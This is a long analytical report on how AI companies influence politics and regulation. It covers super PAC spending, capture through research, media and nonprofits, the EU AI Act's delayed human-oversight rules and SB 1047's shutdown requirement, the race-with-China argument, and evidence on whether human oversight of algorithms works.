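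The votes on data centers are better evidence of public hostility, because voters were deciding directly on AI infrastructure. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most of the measures may have been held in places where opposition was already strong, and a voter can object to a data center's use of water and electricity without having any view on AI safety rules. Still, the results could weaken the industry's structural power, because officials have less reason to compete for data centers that local voters don't want.

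### Why win rates say so little

By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting theirs. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won. Both networks had high win rates even though they wanted different policies, largely because AI groups usually support incumbents, who rarely lose.

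Fairshake's high win rate in 2026 overstates its success. A spokesman said its side had won 86 of 93 races. White counted 74 wins in the 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 in the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to candidates who lost.

Suppose that favorites win 97% of the time without any help and that competitive races are coin flips. A super PAC whose money had no effect at all would then expect to win

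74 × 0.97 + 18 × 0.5 ≈ 81

of those 92 races, or 88%. Fairshake's 84 wins in White's count are only slightly better than that. The competitive races don't prove that the money was useless either. With only 18 races, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points each way, so a fairly large effect could go undetected.

Primaries in safe seats are the exception, because they can decide who holds a seat for years. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober, who won the nomination. Outside money could also have decided three Republican primaries that Leading the Future entered in April, according to Fox News, but President Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates the group supported. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, as Fortune (2026) reported.

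### Did the money backfire?

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some critics argue that it helped the people it was meant to stop. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, and that he thinks the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days before June 30 and attributed the donations to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

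The attacks clearly brought Bores attention and donors, but it is less clear whether they won him votes. His supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did, and their ads could explain his rise just as well. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as a campaign goes on. Polls taken after the first attack ads but before the supportive ones would help separate these effects. Calvin, who supports AI safety rules, has a reason to emphasize the backlash.

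The fundraising is stronger evidence of a backlash. In the contest model, a side loses much of its advantage when its opponents decide they have more at stake. Leading the Future's $8 million campaign drew about $19 million in opposition and made AI regulation a national story. But voters still ranked AI only 29th out of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research, even though it had risen in importance more than any other issue.

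### Are legislators afraid of AI money?

Even a campaign that fails to elect anyone can succeed if it scares other legislators. Molly White told NPR that a major aim of these super PACs was to send a message to candidates considering taking a position on AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg much the same. He added that Public First sends the opposite message, that legislators who push for regulation can count on its support.

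If legislators are afraid, those facing a serious primary challenge should have become less willing to sponsor AI bills after August 2025 than similar legislators who were retiring. Sponsors might also have withdrawn from bills, or removed the parts the industry disliked, soon after hearing from a super PAC. Emails or interviews in which their staff gave the threat as the reason would be stronger evidence. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or records for AI.

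Most public evidence suggests that AI money didn't deter politicians from pursuing regulation. Lasher promised to pursue AI regulation after watching what had happened to Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a race for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs, even though the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds in his campaign for governor of Florida, but Donalds still proposed federal legislation to regulate data centers. Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills introduced.

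These examples include only people who spoke up, however, so a legislator who quietly dropped a bill would not be among them. The number of bills could also have risen because new AI models alarmed legislators, even if the super PACs discouraged some legislators. The changes to the RAISE Act may be a case of deterrence, since Hochul signed the weaker version four months after Leading the Future started. But she had another reason to want the changes, because they brought the law closer to California's.

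The threat probably became less frightening in 2026. Sherrod Brown, whose earlier defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, won despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent on the race. Legislators who sponsor AI bills can now hope for help from Public First. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for only two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, although its donors could easily give more. State legislators with small campaign budgets may still have good reason to worry, since a few hundred thousand dollars could decide a race that few people are following.

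## How do companies shape the debate before any rule is written?

By the time legislators vote on an AI bill, other people have already decided which risks it should cover and supplied most of the facts about them. Companies can influence this early work, often through academics, journalists and nonprofits who have opinions of their own. This influence is harder than a donation to trace or to distinguish from ordinary argument.

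### Four routes into the debate

Agenda-setting affects which problems and solutions policymakers consider. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models, and leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A legislator who needs a starting point can use what companies have already written, and may never consider rules that go further. The companies' version may still be good, and Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

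Information capture is influence over regulators through the information they depend on. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023 than it had about earlier models, although other developers still commonly released such details. Even if a company withholds details only to protect them from competitors, regulators know less. Wei and colleagues class agenda-setting as a kind of information capture, but either can occur without the other. A company can set the agenda with accurate information, or withhold information without proposing any policy.

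Academic capture is influence over what researchers study or conclude. Few universities can afford the computing power to study large models, so many academics depend on companies for it. The leader of one think tank told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favors research "useful to the player that has that infrastructure".

Media capture is influence over how journalists and commentators cover a subject. WIRED reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. According to Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release attacking the campaign, the ads did not disclose their sponsor and the vendors sought out left-of-center influencers. Not all of the press is friendly to the industry,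 however, and some experts described certain outlets as "super anti-tech".

### Which routes worried experts?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. One was with a current congressional staffer, one was with a former staffer, and the rest were with people at universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

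| Means of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Executives' social status or reputation for expertise | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at that time, although many worried about how much influence industry had.

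The table measures what a small, non-random group of experts worried about, which may differ from what worked. Agenda-setting probably also ranked high because the category is so broad. The experts applied the term to arguments against regulation, to companies' choice of safety metrics, and to steering legislators toward some uses of AI and away from others, such as surveillance. The low rank of donations is out of date. The interviews took place about 18 months before Leading the Future started, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their backers to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

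In an interview, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical questions, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Companies also fund some technically trained government staff. The former staffer thought that offices with more technical expertise were at least sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be due to industry influence or to legislators understanding the subject better. A researcher could investigate which by comparing offices with company-funded technical staff to offices that paid for equally qualified staff themselves.

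### Counting influence in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map these methods more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from their own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

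The researchers found 249 instances of capture, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained none. About half of the 100 articles also included an argument that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest ranked third, just ahead of appeals to competitiveness, which appeared in 12.

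Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected a rule. A count of news stories depends on what reporters notice and what editors publish, so it can miss a private meeting that gets a clause removed and include many articles about a campaign that achieved nothing. The count depends just as much on which articles are chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles.

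The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people labeled each article separately, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Some mechanisms also fall well short of regulatory capture. For example, a company that complains about unfair rules counts as "playing victim".

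The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025. Birhane and colleagues suggest that how people frame AI is becoming more important, but acknowledge that changes in Reuters' reporting may have affected their findings. Their paper is useful as a list of things to look for, but their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency needs other evidence.

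### What senators heard about AI

Hearing transcripts are better than news archives for tracing how ideas pass from companies to legislators, because they record who said what and when. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American AI would protect American values and the country's lead over its rivals.

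The best example of a claim changing as it spread is about curing cancer. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

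Another of Leach's examples is weaker. William Dally, an Nvidia executive, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Both were probably repeating a common phrase.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but gives two totals, 16 participants and 21 witnesses, so ten industry representatives would be either 63% or 48%. Leach also lists Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had called for a pause in development, under both academia and industry. The critics shared some of the industry's beliefs. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had also called for a pause, gave the largest estimate of AI's benefits, at $14 quadrillion or more.

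Companies were therefore not the only source of these ideas, and industry witnesses did not argue only for light-touch regulation. Altman used the first hearing to propose licensing. Leach's evidence supports a narrower point about the options senators considered. Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he thought it would not happen, without discussing whether it would be a good idea.

### Do companies flood agencies with evidence?

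Information capture can also mean flooding officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea in November 2026. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages from 40 federal AI dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They then counted the sources each comment cited, adjusting for its length.

| Type of commenter | Estimated sources cited in a comment of typical length |
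|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 9.3 |
| Government | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses cited their own work in about half of their comments, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Thirty-eight organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They also note that the industry often calls for evidence-based policy while supplying relatively little evidence.

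The result is good evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with citations. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies withhold information, because a company that keeps its most important test results secret will also cite few sources. A company can also describe its own data without citing anything. The researchers left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put a lot of technical material. The business category includes companies of every kind, and frontier developers may behave differently from the rest.

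Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. This further complicates the comparison, because companies may leave the careful legal argument to their associations and write shorter statements themselves. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule, since many of the dockets had not led to one.

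### When a nonprofit speaks and a company pays

An agency may trust a company's claim more if a charity or research group agrees with it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines whether corporate donations affect such support. It matches comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts by foundations linked to large companies.

In the year after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. This compares the same pair at different times, so it doesn't just reflect that some companies and charities always work on similar issues. The nonprofit's comments also resembled the company's most closely just after a gift. The agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment when a nonprofit that the company's foundation had recently funded also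 commented. But that result is about how the agency explained the rule, and agencies often discuss comments they don't act on.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. They doubt that companies could time their donations precisely enough in every case for the second explanation to hold, but they can't rule it out.

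Even if no nonprofit changes its mind, the agency can be misled. Suppose that an agency thinks a company's claim is as likely to be right as wrong, and that nonprofits judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. Support from one independent nonprofit should make the agency 80% confident. Now suppose that the company can search among five nonprofits and pay for a comment from one that agrees. If the claim is right, the company will almost certainly find a supporter. If the claim is wrong, its chance of finding one is still

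1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The comment should therefore make the agency only about 60% confident, since 1/(1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.6. An agency that doesn't know about the search or the grant will still be 80% confident, even though every nonprofit gave its honest opinion.

Companies may give large sums to charity for political reasons. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would equal about 35% of what companies spent on federal lobbying.

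Neither paper is specifically about AI, but a campaign in California raised a similar problem. In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) announced support for a ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to check users' ages, give parents more control and ban advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety organizations for their backing. Some people involved did not know OpenAI was paying for it, according to San Francisco Standard reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

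OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company filed with the state in January, lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI", so the funding was not completely secret. But a child safety group has little reason to search campaign finance records before answering a friendly email.

Whether the sponsorship mattered depends partly on what the measure would have done. Common Sense Media called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI had a direct interest in limiting lawsuits, since at least seven families had sued it over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers. A child safety group might have read the clause on lawsuits more carefully if it had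 known OpenAI was paying.

Build American AI is more open about its aims. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would advertise in favor of federal rather than state regulation. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign supporting data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

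### Who pays for research on AI?

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Papers at leading conferences cited industry-funded papers more than other research, and industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another. The industry-funded papers may have been cited more because companies funded better work, or work that needed equipment nobody else had. The figures end before the release of ChatGPT and do not cover other ways researchers depend on companies, such as for access to computing power.

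Better evidence about researchers' independence comes from social media research. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of this research in top journals came from authors who had previously been funded by, collaborated with or worked for the industry, and most of them did not disclose it. Some reviewers and editors also had undisclosed ties. Research with industry ties paid less attention to the effects of platform-wide features. Regulators could therefore lack studies of important questions even if they have many sound studies of minor ones. But the ties may not have caused this difference, since researchers who already preferred other topics may have been more interested in working with companies.

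AI regulators face a similar problem, because the companies they might regulate also control much of the data that scientists need. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes technology different from most other global scientific problems. A company can influence the evidence by deciding which outsiders get data and which internal studies to publish, without paying anyone to reach a particular conclusion.

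Financial ties don't always silence researchers. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large percentage had, yet everyone in the group was very critical of corporate influence. There is less evidence on think tanks. Experts in three of the interviews said similar pressures could arise there but did not estimate how much money was involved.

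### Donors who warn about AI's risks

Philanthropists who worry about AI also try to influence the debate. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic support organizations that warn about AI's harms. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. Much as with corporate grants, the criticism is that groups that share a funder may appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

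Defenders of these grants can reply that donors fund people who already hold such views rather than telling them what to think. This may well be true, but it is also the more innocent explanation for corporate grants, and the calculation with five nonprofits applies to both kinds of grant. A foundation that supports only people who fear a catastrophe can make that fear seem more common among experts than it is.

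A better reply is that the public has trouble organizing for itself, so companies would face less opposition without donors. Industry critics who focus on other harms also depend on foundations. Birhane and colleagues disclose that the AI Accountability Lab, where several of them work, receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Luminate Foundation and others.

That defense is weaker when a donor also has a financial interest in an AI company, though it is not obvious which policy such a donor would want. An investor in Anthropic might gain from rules that the company already follows, but would probably lose money if strict rules slowed down every developer. The groups' behavior when Anthropic's interests conflict with their stated aims would be more informative. Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill in October 2026 as too weak. If any of them had funding from the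 company's allies, their criticism would be good evidence of their independence.

The OpenAI Foundation makes it even harder to separate philanthropy from corporate influence. It shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant from the foundation may hesitate to criticize OpenAI, even if nobody asks it to stay silent. The foundation has also issued subpoenas to nonprofit critics in litigation over OpenAI's restructuring. Parties to a lawsuit often have legitimate reasons to demand documents, but the legal bills may strongly deter a small group from entering another dispute.

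## How does human control of AI come to be treated as an obstacle to innovation?

Companies usually object to a particular legal duty, saying that it costs too much or would help competitors abroad. They rarely argue that people should not control AI.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known duty of this kind, applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. The supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its decisions, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes the act's aim, which is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". A separate article requires the organization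 using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

Having a person approve every decision would be expensive. If a lender's system handles 1,000 applications a day, three-minute reviews would take 50 hours of staff time a day. Article 14 of the EU AI Act usually allows a cheaper arrangement, in which the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in when necessary. The main exception is identifying people by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

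### California's shutdown rule

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to make sure, before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, that it could shut the model down completely.

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, also warned that California would lose AI talent. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, criticized the bill's shutdown rule in an essay for Fortune. She wrote that "this kill switch will devastate the open-source community", because developers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. But legislators had already narrowed the rule to copies of a model that its developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people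 had downloaded.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, written by critics of the industry, describes the bill as baseline documentation and review duties for a very narrow class of models. However, Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported the bill.

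Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that the bill might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could prove just as dangerous, and that it might do so "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The danger of smaller models is a reason to regulate more widely, but OpenAI had already made the argument about innovation. Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His statement is consistent with structural power having influenced him, but a governor who had independently concluded that the bill was badly designed could have written the same thing. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown rule.

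### From "simplification" to delay in the EU

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. He blamed it partly on regulation, counting about 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital markets. "Simplification" became a priority for the European Commission.

Companies then asked for a delay. In June 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman answered, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In September, Draghi also proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.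 On November 19, the Commission proposed postponing those rules in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the proposal was part of a package that also covered privacy and data law, and the Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029.

Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these dates:

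| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

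Article 14 is among the postponed rules, and it will also apply to fewer systems. The explanations at the start of the regulation describe no change to what the article requires. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so one that merely improves performance or convenience does not count. AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028.

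The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring system launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

Some of the changes simplify the law. For instance, a testing body that needs approval under several product laws can now apply once. But postponing a duty does not simplify it. Raposo observes that words such as "simplification" and "burden reduction" made it sound as though legislators had listened to Draghi.

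The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, and the dates support it. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. They missed a deadline in April 2025, before the companies' July letter, and another that August. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament. Without standards, a company can still comply, but it has no easy way to prove it. Industry experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write these standards, so industry may have contributed to the lateness, but such committees are often slow anyway.

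Companies also failed to get some of what they wanted. In the July letter, they asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but legislators left those rules in place. The Commission had proposed ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but legislators kept a weaker duty to take measures to support staff knowledge. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call for simplification. That may describe the proposal fairly, but it is less accurate for the final law.

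Pressure also came from businesses other than AI developers. Negotiators missed a late April 2026 target because they disagreed about the rules for products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The German machine builders' association, VDMA, had lobbied to move machinery out of the act's main rules. Its members mostly use AI in their products, so their success is weak evidence of how much political power AI developers gain from their wealth.

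### The race with China

Birhane and colleagues found that the most common justification in the news articles they studied was that regulation stifles innovation. This argument is stronger when a rival country could benefit. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Leach found that participants in the Senate's AI hearings portrayed some alternative approaches to regulation as anti-American.

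In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. In his account, its supporters promise a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater security. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, that good rules often help innovation, and that unregulated AI would give more people tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

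To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose two countries each decide whether to drop their safety rules. If only one country drops its rules, it gains an advantage worth *a* and its rival loses the same amount. Each country that drops its rules also creates accident risks, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 2.

| | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps its rules | 0 | −*a* − 2 |
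| Country drops its rules | *a* − 2 | −4 |

If *a* is 3, each country does better by dropping its rules, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival keeps its rules, and −4 instead of −5 if the rival drops them. Both countries therefore drop their rules and get −4, although both would get 0 if they kept them. This is the trap in Abiri's title, and the countries need an agreement to escape it. But if *a* is only 1, because rivals catch up within months, each country does better by keeping its rules, even if the other drops its own.

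Abiri's figures from early 2025 suggest that *a* is small. However, a narrow gap on benchmarks can coexist with a larger one in computing power, and even a short lead could be valuable if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Fast diffusion also weakens part of his case, since American rules can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading if foreign developers soon match it.

The race argument is weakest against the kind of human oversight the EU requires. A stop button on a hiring system does not slow the training of a frontier model. SB 1047 did apply to training, but a developer loses little time by being able to shut a model down unless it has to do so. The argument is stronger against requirements to test a model or get approval before release, which are more likely to cause delays.

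National security can also be a reason for oversight. In 2025, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name, and Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, the same body was preparing to review AI models for the administration, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

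### Technical safety as a substitute for oversight

Companies can also argue that binding rules are premature because the science of AI safety is still developing. Yew and Judge examine how this works for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Leading developers have promised to add certain protections if a model reaches a given level of capability. They describe evaluations as rigorous when they justify relying on these promises, but describe the same science as immature when they argue against detailed laws. In its letter on SB 1047, for example, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

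Yew and Judge are right that the two claims fit together awkwardly, but both can be partly true. A test may be good enough to guide a developer's own decisions but too unreliable to write into law. The letter is also a poor example of a company trying to avoid binding rules altogether, because Anthropic wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes.

Yew and Judge also analyze alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developer intends. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, one AI system judges another's answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human reviewers. Yew and Judge report that the European Parliament's archive unit said this method "ensures" that an AI follows its rules. An official who believes that may see less need for a person who can override the system. But training only makes bad behavior less likely, so someone still has to notice when the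 training fails. Yew and Judge do not claim that these methods are ineffective, or show that any law became weaker because of them.

In 2021, Google asked legislators to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, and the final version contains such an exemption. But the exemption does not extend to high-risk systems, so an open-source hiring tool must still meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

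Economic theory partly supports both sides of the argument over voluntary standards. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers and finds that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off. It finds better outcomes when developers can choose whether to make a safety pledge and those who break it are punished. This supports enforceable pledges, but most companies' promises are not enforceable.

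*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. Weak rules on the specialist alone can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance because each can count on the other's effort. These results weaken the case for regulating only how people use AI, a view common among developers and investors. Both results depend on the paper's assumptions about the industry, and neither has been tested against data on AI laws.

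### Does regulation reduce innovation?

Some regulation does reduce innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, studied French labor laws that apply once a company has 50 employees. A company just below that size has a reason not to grow, and so less reason to develop new products. A smaller share of companies just below the threshold filed patents, and innovation at those companies also responded less when demand for their products rose. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the rules reduced innovation by more than 5%, about as much as a 2.5% tax on profits would. The loss was mostly in minor improvements, with little effect on major inventions.

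The EU's amendments extend some of the AI Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, partly to ease the transition as companies grow. Companies still lose these concessions when they outgrow the new limit, but fewer companies grow that large.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, seems to have had a much larger effect on one market. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. They estimated that the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. Their estimate leaves out the benefits of better privacy, which were the purpose of the law. The GDPR also applied to almost every app that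 handled personal data, while Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

Other rules have encouraged innovation or changed its direction. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), by Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre, examined the EU's carbon market, which makes companies pay for their emissions. Regulated companies increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% compared with similar unregulated companies, without reducing their other patenting. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a carbon price gives companies a reason to invent low-carbon technology. An oversight rule would have a similar effect only if it led companies to build better tools for monitoring and correcting AI.

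Supporters of regulation often argue from history. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) notes that the risk of a fatal crash was 1 in 25,000 on American or Canadian flights in 1959 and is now 1 in 29 million in the US or EU. Safety rules deserve some of the credit, but so do better engines and navigation. The example shows that an industry can innovate under strict rules, but not how much it would have innovated without them.

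Their other main example, drug regulation, can support either side. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress began requiring companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. Some of the lost drugs would have been useless, but how many is still disputed.

Nobody can yet measure how Article 14 affects innovation, because it does not apply until December 2027. The French and GDPR studies make it reasonable to expect some loss of innovation, especially among small suppliers. They don't show that the loss would exceed the benefit, which depends on whether human oversight prevents harm.

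### Does human oversight work?

One of the best arguments against oversight rules comes from Ben Green, a critic of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". People defer to an algorithm's wrong advice, override its good advice, and often can't tell the two apart. Green argues that oversight rules can therefore do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and letting officials blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

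Experiments support part of this. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, a reviewer who checks every decision may therefore reduce accuracy more often. But a reviewer who makes the average decision slightly worse may still be worth having if they can stop a rare disaster.

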